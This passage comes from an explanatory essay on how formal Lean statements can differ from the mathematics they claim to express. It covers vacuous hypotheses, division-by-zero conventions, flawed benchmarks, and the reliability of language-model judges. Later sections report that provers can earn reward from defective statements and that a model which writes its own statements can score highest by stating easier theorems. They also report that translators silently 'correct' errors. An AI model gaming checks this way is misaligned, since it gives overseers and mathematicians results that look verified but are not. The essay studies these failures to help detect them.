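    (hs : IsCompact s) (hne : s.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f s) :
    ∀ y ∈ s, ∃ x ∈ s, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The statement now requires only that for each y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y), and x = y always works. The theorem is therefore true of every function on every set, whether or not the function has a maximum.

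| Version | Does the statement compile? | What happens with a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | yes | Lean accepts it; Mathlib already contains the theorem |
| Without "nonempty" | yes | every attempt fails, but Lean accepts a proof of the negation |
| Quantifiers reversed | yes | Lean accepts a one-line proof |

Lean's reports on the faithful and reversed versions are almost the same. Both proofs pass the kernel, and neither needs an axiom beyond the standard three. Lean normally warns that `hs`, `hne` and `hf` are unused variables in the reversed version, which is the only hint that something is wrong. The warning is worth following up, although an unused hypothesis may just mean that the author has proved something more general than necessary.

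For the version without "nonempty", the error message depends on the attempt. An author who cites Mathlib's theorem is left with the goal `s.Nonempty`, which is the missing hypothesis. An automated prover may run out of time, which doesn't show whether the statement is false or only hard to prove.

### Subtraction, division and other operations that always return something

A function in Lean has to return a value for every argument of its type. Mathlib could have made division demand a proof that the divisor isn't zero, but then every formula with a fraction in it would need such a proof. Instead, division by zero returns 0, and the theorems about division carry the condition. This doesn't lead to a contradiction: the rule that a / b × b = a has the hypothesis b ≠ 0, so nobody can apply it to 1 / 0. It does mean that a formula can look familiar and mean something else. Lean accepts proofs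 of all three of these statements:

```
theorem A : ∃ m n : ℕ, 0 < n ∧ m ^ 2 - 2 * n ^ 2 = 0

theorem B : ∀ x : ℝ, 0 ≤ x → x ^ (1 / 2) ≤ 1

theorem C : ∀ x : ℕ → ℝ,
  {p : ℕ × ℕ | |x (p.1 + p.2) - x p.1| ≤ 1 / (p.2 : ℝ)}.Infinite
```

Theorem A is true in Lean because subtraction on the natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. Taking m = n = 1 satisfies it, since 1 - 2 = 0. In ordinary mathematics, the theorem would mean that m² = 2n² for some positive whole numbers m and n, which is false because it would make the square root of 2 a fraction. Writing `m ^ 2 = 2 * n ^ 2` avoids the subtraction and restores the intended meaning.

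Theorem B looks like the claim that no square root exceeds 1, but Lean computes the exponent 1 / 2 in the natural numbers, where division discards the remainder and gives 0. The theorem is therefore about x⁰, which is 1 for every x. The exponent should have been `(1 / 2 : ℝ)`. The position of the annotation matters, because converting the result of 1 / 2 to a real number after the division still gives 0.

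On paper, Theorem C would mean that for an infinite sequence x of real numbers, infinitely many pairs (m, n) satisfy |x(m+n) − x(m)| ≤ 1/n. A mathematician takes for granted that n is at least 1, and the claim is then false for the sequence of squares, where only the pair m = 0, n = 1 qualifies. The Lean statement omits the condition 0 < n, so n may be 0. Since 1 / 0 = 0 in Lean, the inequality then becomes |x(m) − x(m)| ≤ 0, which every pair (m, 0) satisfies for every sequence.

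Mathlib has many more conventions of this sort. It defines the derivative of a function as 0 wherever the function is not differentiable, so "the derivative of |x| at 0 is 0" is a theorem. It also assigns 0 to the integral of a non-integrable function and to the square root of a negative number. A reader should therefore find every minus sign, fraction, root, limit, derivative and integral in the statement, and check which type of number it works on and what value it takes where the operation is normally undefined.

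### Hypotheses that nothing can satisfy

Under Tarski's definition of truth, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false. A theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other is therefore true whatever its conclusion is. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true. Its proof derives the contradiction and then uses the rule that anything follows from `False`.

Here is a "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes:

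```
theorem goldbach (sub_add : ∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a)
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n :=
  absurd (sub_add 0 1) (by decide)
```

The hypothesis `sub_add` is false on the natural numbers, where 0 - 1 + 1 is 1 and not 0, though it looks like a harmless identity from school algebra that was assumed to save proving it. The proof gets a contradiction by applying it to 0 and 1, and uses nothing about primes.

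A false axiom would do the same damage, but `#print axioms` would list it. A false hypothesis is part of the statement, so the command doesn't list it, and only someone who reads the statement can catch it.

Contradictions between hypotheses are usually harder to see than this one. Two conditions may each be reasonable but exclude each other, or a structure with a dozen fields may have requirements that no object can meet all at once. Careful reading does not reliably catch such contradictions, but Lean can help find them.

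### Tests that a reader can run

Programmers test a function by running it on inputs for which they know the answer, and formal statements can be tested in a similar way. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, are asked to include small proved facts about every new definition. Such tests and supporting lemmas make up 36.4% of the collection.

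The easiest test is to prove that something satisfies the hypotheses. For the extreme value theorem, the interval from 0 to 1 and the function f(x) = x satisfy them. No such proof exists in the Goldbach example, and trying to write one would soon reveal the contradiction in its hypotheses. Passing the test rules out contradictory hypotheses but doesn't show that the objects the author had in mind satisfy them, so a typical example is a better choice than a degenerate one like the empty set.

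A reader can also check a formal statement by proving known special cases. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular, and a well-known conjecture is that one exists for every size 4k. Formal Conjectures suggests stating the general conjecture together with the solved cases, k up to 166, and the first open one, k = 167. If a prover disproves a solved case, something is wrong with the definitions, while a successful proof is evidence only about the case it covers.

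Known non-examples often reveal more. Suppose somebody defines a prime as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself:

```
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

This holds for 2, 3, 5 and every other prime, so all the positive tests pass. It also holds for 1, which mathematicians exclude, and trying to prove `¬ MyPrime 1` reveals the error. For the extreme value theorem, the natural non-example is f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, which has no maximum. The faithful conclusion fails there, as it should, but the reversed conclusion still holds, so it cannot mean that f has a maximum.

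Another test is to have the statement written again, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the first version, and prove the two versions equivalent. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) bases its whole approach on a related idea, characterizing a statement by what it implies and what implies it. Both directions matter because a statement that is too strong still implies everything the intended one does, and a statement that is too weak still follows from everything that implies the intended one.

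However, any two provable statements are provably equivalent, because a provable statement follows from any assumption. The faithful extreme value theorem is provably equivalent to the reversed one, and even to 1 + 1 = 2. Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness by provable equivalence, so their definition, taken literally, cannot distinguish one theorem from another. Their program reduces this problem by allowing only 30 seconds for each proof. A human tester should compare parts of the statements instead. For arbitrary `s` and `f`, the faithful and reversed conclusions are not equivalent, as the open interval shows. Even a good equivalence proof can't rule out that both statements rest on the same misunderstanding of the claim.

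Finally, one can try to prove the statement's negation. If this succeeds, the statement is false as written, so either the formalization or the conjecture is wrong. Formal Conjectures has AlphaProof attempt proofs and disproofs across the whole collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find misstatements. We learn very little from a failed attempt, because the statement could be true, or false but hard to disprove.

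Applied to the three versions of the extreme value theorem, the tests give these results:

| Test | Faithful | Without "nonempty" | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can something satisfy the hypotheses? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the conclusion hold for f(x) = x on [0, 1]? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it fail, as it should, without the endpoints? | yes | yes | **no** |
| Is the negation provable? | no | **yes** | no |
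| Is the whole statement provably equivalent to Mathlib's? | yes | **no** | yes |

The first two tests miss both mistakes, and no test in the table catches both.

### Open problems that machines solved in the wrong form

When a student formalizes a textbook theorem incorrectly, the attempt to prove it usually exposes the mistake. An open problem has no known proof to compare with, and a prover that tries thousands of approaches is good at finding a case the author forgot to exclude. Several examples come from the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed well over a thousand. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and many have Lean versions in Formal Conjectures.

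Formal Conjectures distinguishes misstatements by where they come from. In a translation error, the informal text is clear and the formalizer got it wrong. In an underspecified problem, the text is correct but leaves out something readers are expected to know. In a source error, the informal text itself is not what its author intended. At least 83% of the 291 misstatements the project had fixed were translation errors. The others are harder for a Lean expert to repair because repairing them requires knowledge of the field.

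Erdős problem 480 seems to have been mistranslated into formal language. Harmonic, which develops a prover called Aristotle, announced in late 2025 that Aristotle had solved several open Erdős problems. The mathematician John Baez later corrected his own post on the subject, noting that Aristotle's proof for problem 480 was trivial and relied on an error in the formalization. That left two of the three problems he had counted.

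#### Problem 124

One of those two was problem 124, which Boris Alexeev had given to Aristotle. The problem starts with some whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the starting numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

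News of the solution spread on 30 November 2025. Buzzard's first response in Nguyễn's thread was that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm the statement before everyone got excited, since there seemed to be an issue with the formal version. The formal version did contain a hypothesis that didn't belong there, but according to Formal Conjectures this was harmless because Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

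Bloom found a more serious discrepancy. Erdős had asked the question in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, in which the powers include d⁰ = 1. The proof then takes only a few lines. Let x be any of the available powers greater than 1. For each chosen d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding these up over all the chosen numbers gives at least x − 1. So each power is at most 1 more than the sum of all the smaller ones. The totals we can reach therefore have no gaps and include every whole number.

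Erdős and three colleagues first posed the problem in a 1996 paper, which leaves out the power 1. The sums are then too small for this argument, and Bloom observed that Aristotle's proof appeared not to cover that version. The easier version comes from two rather obscure problem collections published in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem there, though Bloom also found it odd that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument. He judged the solved version to be about as hard as a competition problem. So the proof was correct and the Lean statement matched something Erdős had published, but the harder 1996 version was still open.

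#### Problem 741

In problem 741 the difficulty was the word "density". Suppose the sums of pairs from a set A of whole numbers have positive density. Can we always split A into two parts so that the sums of pairs from each part also have positive density? The density of a set is the proportion of the first N whole numbers that belong to it, in the limit as N grows. For some sets this proportion fluctuates without approaching a limit, so mathematicians also use the upper density, which is the largest value the proportion keeps returning to, and the lower density, which is the smallest.

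Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Erdős statements that people had formalized by then, and resolved nine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) examines these results. The answer to problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density remains open. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the nine results unambiguously settled four problems. Two others remain open because the system resolved only some of the parts or a variant.

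They wanted to avoid such disputes in their own benchmark, so where a problem allowed several readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. He also reviewed every machine-written statement.

Sometimes the informal source itself needs correcting. Problem 978 was whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many values f(n) are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime to the power k − 2 divides them. People who tried to formalize this noticed that for some polynomials a single such prime power divides *every* value, which makes the answer trivially no. After several attempts, the published problem was changed to require that no prime power does this and to restrict k in two ways.

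### What the Lean community asks of people who claim a famous result

Rute opened his discussion of standards in December 2025 because amateurs had begun to post Lean code as evidence that they had solved famous problems, often with an AI model as co-author. Professional mathematicians who don't know Lean had also started using models to formalize their arguments. Neither group had clear guidance on what counted as success.

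The Lean community's page comes closest to a set of rules. The code should be in a project that fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib, so that others can rebuild it. It should compile, and the build should include the file with the main theorem. The proof should use only the three standard axioms, and it should prove what the author claims it proves. The page gives no command for checking that last point. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of some famous results, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For anything else, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

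Rute wanted the community to go further and prepare targets for many open problems in advance, in files that import only Mathlib. An author and a critic would then at least be arguing about the same statement. Joseph Myers, another participant, pointed out that Mathlib would first need the necessary definitions. Formal Conjectures contained thousands of lines of its own definitions, and a sceptic would have to read them all. Rute was willing to allow additional axioms in exceptional cases, for instance for an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalize, but he reckoned that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

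Alexeev thought the page should warn about misformalization by name, since he considered it the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Buzzard doubted that the people who most need such advice would read it, because they believe their language model's output.

Timothy Chow drew a distinction that seems to me the most important one in the thread for everyday mathematics.

Checking a claimed proof of a well-known conjecture is easier than checking that Lean has validated some lemma in a preprint, because many people have examined the conjecture's statement. For the lemma, an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the printed one, even with a cooperative author. Chow suggested setting that problem aside and starting with the famous conjectures.

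Formal statements written in advance have since proved useful for open problems. In 2026, after mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, formal proofs confirmed both results using statements already in the Formal Conjectures collection. OpenAI's formalization of its Navier–Stokes result also used the collection's statement, with only technical changes. Since other people had written these statements before the proofs existed, nobody could have adjusted them to fit. The statements can still contain unnoticed mistakes, so the maintainers inspect the statement by hand whenever somebody proves or disproves an open conjecture in the collection.

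## How often machine-written statements are wrong, and how well software detects it

Language models now translate tens of thousands of statements for benchmarks, training sets and checks of published papers, too many for people to read with the care they can give to one famous conjecture. Developers therefore use software to judge the translations, and people label a sample by hand to measure how well the software does this.

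The error rate of human translators provides a baseline for machines. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people formalized by hand and reviewed. The team then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for misstatements. The models found mistakes that the reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50. In another 7 papers, the printed theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team checked these findings and fixed all the problems before release. At least 22% of the reviewed human translations had therefore been wrong, although research theorems are about the hardest material to translate.

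### Compiling and being right

In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. They had models translate the definitions and statements into Lean and reported three rates. The compile rate is the share of translations that Lean can read. The faithfulness rate is the share of compiled translations that mean the same as the English. Correctness is the share of all translations that pass both tests.

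| System | Compile | Of those, faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B, statements | 27.3% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Goedel 32B, statements | 23.2% | 30.6% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b at its best, statements | 21.7% | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| ReForm 8B, statements | 19.0% | 48.4% | 9.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b at its best, definitions | 28.5% | 58.5% | 16.7% |

About eleven of every twelve statements Kimina's translator gets to compile have the wrong meaning, yet a developer who looked only at compile rates would pick it.

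These figures are low partly for reasons other than mistranslation. Some passages can't be understood on their own, such as an exercise that refers to a system of equations from an earlier example. In a hand-checked sample, about 10% of the extracted passages were cut off or mislabeled. Other passages need definitions that Mathlib lacks, and the best model got 2.6% right on the roughly 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites.

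The models were also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. On their own research-level test, Jana and colleagues found that the coding agent Claude Code gave semantically correct output for 41.9% of items within four attempts, and for 79.8% with their system AIProver added. But many statements that compile are still wrong. The same paper cites ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples, on which the best agent got 61.8% of statements to compile but only 11.2% right.

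### Asking a language model

The faithfulness figures for MathAtlas come from a language model called CriticLean, because there were too many translations to label by hand. A model used as a judge receives the English text, the Lean statement and instructions on what to compare, then classifies the pair as matching or not.

To measure how often such judges are right, Patel and colleagues built a test set called MA-Align. They used gpt-oss-120b to translate 200 passages from MathAtlas. All the translations compiled, and annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in mathematics labelled each one as aligned or misaligned. The team chose the items so that both labels were well represented, so guessing would score roughly 50%. The larger version of CriticLean agreed with the annotators on 75% of statements and 80% of definitions, although it scores 86.4% on an older benchmark with easier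 mathematics. GPT-5.2, using instructions that the team had tuned on examples from MathAtlas, agreed on 80% of statements and 86% of definitions. The team still used CriticLean for the main results because it is open and cheaper to run.

So the judge behind the table is wrong about one statement in four, and there is no simple way to correct for this. If it wrongly accepted 25% of the unfaithful statements from every system, it would have accepted at least about a quarter of Kimina's translations, but it accepted 8.4%. Its error rate must depend on which system produced the translations, so the small differences between systems in the table mean little.

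A typical mistake is for the judge to choose one reading of an ambiguous statement and judge only that reading. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, using 85 pairs of English and Lean statements that match on one reasonable reading of the English but not on another. The correct answer is that more context is needed to decide whether the pair matches. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models they tried, recognized this in 28.2% of cases and gave a definite verdict in the rest. When they supplied the missing context, it judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases. A model used as a judge therefore needs the source's conventions and definitions along with the sentence.

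### Translating back into English

Another common method avoids comparing English with Lean directly:

1. A model translates the English into Lean, and Lean checks that the result compiles.
2. A second model, which doesn't see the original, translates the Lean back into English.
3. A third model compares the two English texts.

The second step is the weak point, because the translator tends to follow how the Lean text looks rather than what it means. For example, the earlier statement that m² − 2n² = 0 for some positive natural numbers m and n is true in Lean because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. Translated back symbol by symbol, it reads "there are positive whole numbers m and n with m² − 2n² = 0". This matches an English original with the same wording, which is false under ordinary subtraction, so comparing the two does not reveal the error.

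Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared automated judging with human review on miniF2F, whose 488 competition problems exist in both English and Lean. Their figures for the test half of the original benchmark include runs with one attempt per problem and runs with up to 128:

| Translator | Judge, 1 attempt | People, 1 attempt | Judge, 128 attempts | People, 128 attempts |
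|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 49.6% | 55.3% | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 58.6% | 88.1% | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the automated judge was too strict. With 128 attempts, the score it gave Herald nearly doubled, while the human score rose by about seven points. This is expected when a program keeps trying until a judge accepts a translation. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad translations is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or more than 99%. A judge that is adequate for measuring a translator can therefore be useless for choosing among its outputs. Ospanov and colleagues point out that published accuracy figures of around 97% for these translators were obtained by repeating attempts until a judge accepted one.

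### Matching phrase by phrase

A verdict on a whole statement doesn't reveal what the judge compared. Feng and colleagues therefore ask the model to show its work. It receives the English statement, the passages from the source that it depends on, the Lean statement, and the Lean definitions. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects a phrase on the English side and the piece of Lean that expresses it, and links the two. A phrase may have no counterpart, as when the translator forgot a hypothesis.
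2. It labels each link as faithful or unfaithful.
3. The statement as a whole counts as unfaithful if any link does.

One example comes from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. A linear algebra textbook says early on that its scalars may be real or complex, and a later exercise relies on this convention without repeating it. ProofNet's Lean version of the exercise allowed only complex scalars. Linking the convention to the part of the Lean text that fixes the scalars shows exactly where the error is. The benchmark's experts had accepted this Lean statement, and others later corrected it in a revised benchmark called ProofNet-Verified.

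Feng and colleagues' test set, FaithAlign, has 460 items with 4,982 links, and 750 of those links are unfaithful. Four graduate-level experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months on the labels, and a second annotator reviewed every item. Feng and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

GPT-6 Astra judged whole statements with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items. That figure was 4.5% for items with two or more defects, which implies about 71% for items with one. When an item had exactly two defects, Astra usually found one and missed the other. It scored 47.8% for locating defects, on a measure that combines how many real defects a model finds with how many of its reports are right.

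Most of the missed defects were in phrases that the models never linked to anything, so the typical error is an omission. The models did worst on defects that depended on the surrounding text, leaving about three quarters of them unlinked. Repeating the check on the same statement doesn't help much, because on average a model missed the same defects, nearly two thirds of the total, in all three runs. A statement may still have other defects after a user repairs the one reported, so it makes sense to check the repaired statement afresh and to look by hand for conditions that the source states elsewhere.

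### Proving equivalence with a reference statement

Where someone has already written a trusted formal version, it seems natural to ask Lean for a proof that the new version is equivalent to it. Such a proof would not depend on any model's judgement. But between two theorems the test is empty, as the reversed extreme value theorem showed. In Lean, the reason comes down to two lines:

```
theorem any_two {P Q : Prop} (p : P) (q : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
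  ⟨fun _ => q, fun _ => p⟩
```

Here `p` and `q` are proofs of P and Q. To get from P to Q, the term ignores its assumption, marked by the underscore, and returns `q`. Any two statements that Lean can refute are also equivalent. A strong prover makes this problem worse, because it can find `p` and `q` by itself.

Developers respond by restricting the steps that a proof of equivalence may use. The strictest version requires the two statements to be interchangeable by computation alone, as `n + 0` and `n` are for the kernel. This excludes unrelated theorems, but it also fails to match `a = b` with `b = a`, although they mean the same. BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) relaxes this requirement by allowing some further steps. Each added step lets the check accept more correct rewordings but also increases the risk that it will accept unrelated theorems.

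Mohammad and Sheikh's method checks a Lean statement against the English without needing a reference. A model reads the English theorem and writes probes, which are statements that should follow from the theorem and near misses that should not. A program translates the probes into Lean, tries to derive each one from the candidate statement within a time limit, and checks whether the results match the predictions. On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful pairs and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language-model judge detected 63.3% of the unfaithful pairs.

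There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Mohammad and Sheikh define their errors as ones that still compile, yet they report that a compile check caught 41.2% of the unfaithful statements, which is hard to explain. The time limit also makes the verdict depend on how strong the prover is. If a near miss happens to be a true theorem, a weak prover fails to derive it from the candidate, as predicted. A stronger one proves it without using the candidate, and the program wrongly reports a defect.

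### Searching for counterexamples

The remaining method ignores the English and checks whether the formal statement is false or vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) presents programs that do this in Lean. One searches for concrete values that make the hypotheses true and the conclusion false. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Others look for risky operations, such as division, and try to prove that they are safe, for example that the divisor isn't zero. They print a warning if they can't find a proof.

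They ran these programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, Lean could certify the fault, for instance with a counterexample. The rest are warnings that a person or a language model has to sort through, because the safety condition may hold for a reason the program can't detect. The same problem can appear in several of the 13 versions, so the counts don't give an error rate.

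An early version of the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench contained a faulty statement in which N was supposed to be the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period, and the hypotheses contradict each other.

A certified counterexample is the strongest evidence that any of these methods gives, because nobody has to trust a judge. Searching for counterexamples typically misses statements that are true but don't mean what was intended, such as the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers reversed. Failure to prove a statement is much weaker evidence against it. Experts could prove 78% of a sample of the machine-made lemmas in *MathlibLemma* (2026) that models had left unsolved. Most of the rest lacked a hypothesis.

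Human auditors can also misjudge the effect of a missing hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the kernel of T only in 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they describe as necessary, but the theorem holds without it. By the axiom of choice, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the kernel has both properties. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

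### When the original is wrong

All the tests so far assume that the English is correct. But developers also want to use Lean to check language models' reasoning, by translating each step and trying to prove it, and for this purpose the wrong steps matter most. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a translator can fail. The step "a > b and b > c, so a > c", for real numbers, can illustrate them.

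- In *error induction*, the step is valid and the formal version is false, for example because the translator wrote c > a.
- In *silent correction*, the step is invalid and the formal version is true. The author wrote "so c > a", and the translator turned it into a > c.
- In *semantic drift*, truth and falsity come out right but the meaning doesn't. A translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would drift completely.

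To measure error induction and silent correction, they took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, on problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. GPT-5.2 altered each step slightly to make it wrong. Three language models judged that the alteration had worked in 97.8% of cases, and on a sample of 219 steps human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement 95.9% of the time. Each translator then formalized both versions of every step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove and to refute each result. Refuting the formalization of a valid step shows error induction, while proving that of an invalid step shows silent correction. Steps whose formalizations the prover could neither prove nor refute were not counted as failures, so the measured failure rate is a lower bound.

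In one example, a step derives the number 45 from the equation 3ˣ = 5. Kimina's translator made x a real number in this correct version. When 45 was changed to 51, the translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis is impossible and the wrong conclusion follows from it.

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialized translators (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). All four specialized translators silently corrected many errors. Goedel was the best of the four at preserving valid steps and had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. When the team replaced GPT 5.2's alterations with simple rule-based ones, the share of wrong steps for which Goedel produced a provable statement rose another 9 to 11 percentage points on those sets. The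 general models corrected far fewer errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower overall failure rates than Goedel on every set.

The likely cause is training that favours statements a prover can prove. A translator that repairs a slip may be convenient for someone who wants a theorem, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to find the slip. The benchmark can't measure semantic drift, since a translator that turned every true statement into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

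### Does the formal proof follow the argument?

A formal statement can be faithful to the original theorem even if its proof has nothing to do with the proof on paper. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, which is harmless if the only question is whether the theorem is true. But when an AI system produces a Lean proof of a theorem that a mathematician has already published an argument for, the Lean proof confirms the published argument only if it follows that argument.

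Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, using the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. In Proposition 6 of Book I, Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. He supposes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece of it equal to the shorter side, and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal the whole, which is impossible. A Lean proof can instead lay the triangle on its mirror image and finish in one step. Lean accepts this proof, which would be valid even if Euclid's argument were not.

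They propose five conditions that a faithful proof has to meet:

1. The steps into which they divide the written proof cover all of it, in order.
2. Each step makes a single assertion, with its assumptions marked.
3. The formal version of each assertion and assumption means the same as the original.
4. The formal assertions appear in the same order as the written ones.
5. If a step cites an earlier proposition, the formal proof has used that proposition by then.

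Scripts check conditions 1, 4 and 5. Experts check conditions 2 and 3, so they again have to compare meanings, this time for every sentence of the proof. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A formal proof can't match Euclid's exactly, because it has to fill in what he left out.

Their system, Pistis, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write proofs that meet these conditions. Fourteen researchers and students compared its proofs of 30 propositions with those from an earlier project, LeanEuclid, without knowing which was which. Over 127 reviews, they gave Pistis an average score of 4.52 for following the text step by step, and LeanEuclid 3.68. They preferred Pistis overall in 62.2% of comparisons.

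The method's more useful result may be the problems it found in the text. Across 92 propositions, the team marked 50 gaps (33 of them unproved assumptions) and two wrong citations in the English edition. One cites Proposition I-9, on halving an angle, where Euclid halves a line and the correct reference is I-10. An ordinary proof search would have proved the theorem without encountering the wrong reference. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that how large an omission must be to count as a gap is partly a matter of taste. Geometry with short, explicit steps is also a favourable case for the method.

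### What flawed statements do to scores and training

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 statements and 50 of them, or 5%, are defective in a way that makes them easy to prove. A model proves 90% of the defective statements and 20% of the sound ones, which is 45 and 190 statements respectively. About 19% of its 235 successes are then on defective statements, and its overall score is 23.5%, compared with 20% on the sound statements alone.

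In general, if a share d of the statements is defective, and the model proves a share q of those and a share p of the sound ones, the defective share of its successes is

dq / (dq + (1 − d)p).

Even when 5% of the statements are defective in each collection, the share of proved statements that are defective depends heavily on how hard the sound ones are. If the model proves 60% of the sound statements, the share falls to about 7%. If it proves 2%, as it might with open problems, the share is 70%, and most of its apparent discoveries are misstatements.

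Defects can also make a statement impossible to prove, which lowers scores, and audits have found both kinds of defect. Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the English and the Lean in more than half of miniF2F's problems. In many cases the Lean version was simpler, for example because it left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption. Sixteen statements were unprovable, so a perfect score, such as Mistral's for Leanstral 1.5, presumably refers to a corrected version of the benchmark.

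They also tested systems that start from the English problem, as a contestant would. Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-V2 together produced a proof that Lean accepted for 77.5% of the test problems. This fell to 49.2% when they gave no credit for proofs of heavily simplified versions. On their corrected benchmark, the same pair scored 69.7% under this stricter rule, so much of the loss came from the benchmark, not the systems.

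PutnamBench had fewer known problems, such as the two overly easy statements discovered in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 episode. Some faults also come from the English source. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u are swapped in the formula, and a faithful translation of the problem is false.

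Correcting a benchmark creates new versions of it, so scores reported under the same name may not be comparable. Ospanov and colleagues rewrote more than 300 Lean statements and released two versions of miniF2F, one close to the original and one with the full competition wording, where the solver also has to find the answer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also released corrected versions of the benchmarks they audited. They list five earlier variants of miniF2F and note that papers often don't specify which one they used.

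In the example, a prover in training would earn 19% of its rewards by proving defective statements. This probably does limited harm if the prover practises on a fixed set of translated problems, although contradictory hypotheses reward it for looking for contradictions. Feng and colleagues describe how developers of provers such as Goedel-Prover filter their translated problems with automated judges and checks for contradictory hypotheses. If a filter rejected 93% of the defective statements in the example and kept 93% of the sound ones, the defective share of the successes would drop from 19% to just under 2%. The drop may be smaller in practice, because the defects that get past a judge may be the ones that a prover exploits most easily.

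Training a model that writes the statement as well as the proof is riskier. If the only reward is for getting Lean to accept the proof, the model scores highest by stating an easier theorem. Jana and colleagues therefore score AIProver's output on meaning too, on a scale from 0 to 1. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30, the right theorem with an unfinished proof earns 0.50, and only the right theorem with a complete proof earns 0.90 or more. The share of their model's output that was semantically correct rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. They changed the surrounding software and the fine-tuning method at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is due to the reward.

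## How far the interpretation can itself be made formal

The methods in the last section either compare a formal statement with other formal statements or rely on the judgment of a person or a language model. A short argument suggests that nobody can build a tool that certifies that a formal statement matches the claim behind it, as the kernel certifies proofs.

### The regress argument

1. A mechanical check compares formal expressions with each other.
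2. The claim that people care about exists in ordinary language and in the way they use it.
3. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches this claim, someone must therefore write the claim down formally first.
4. Whether this new formal version matches the claim is the same question again.

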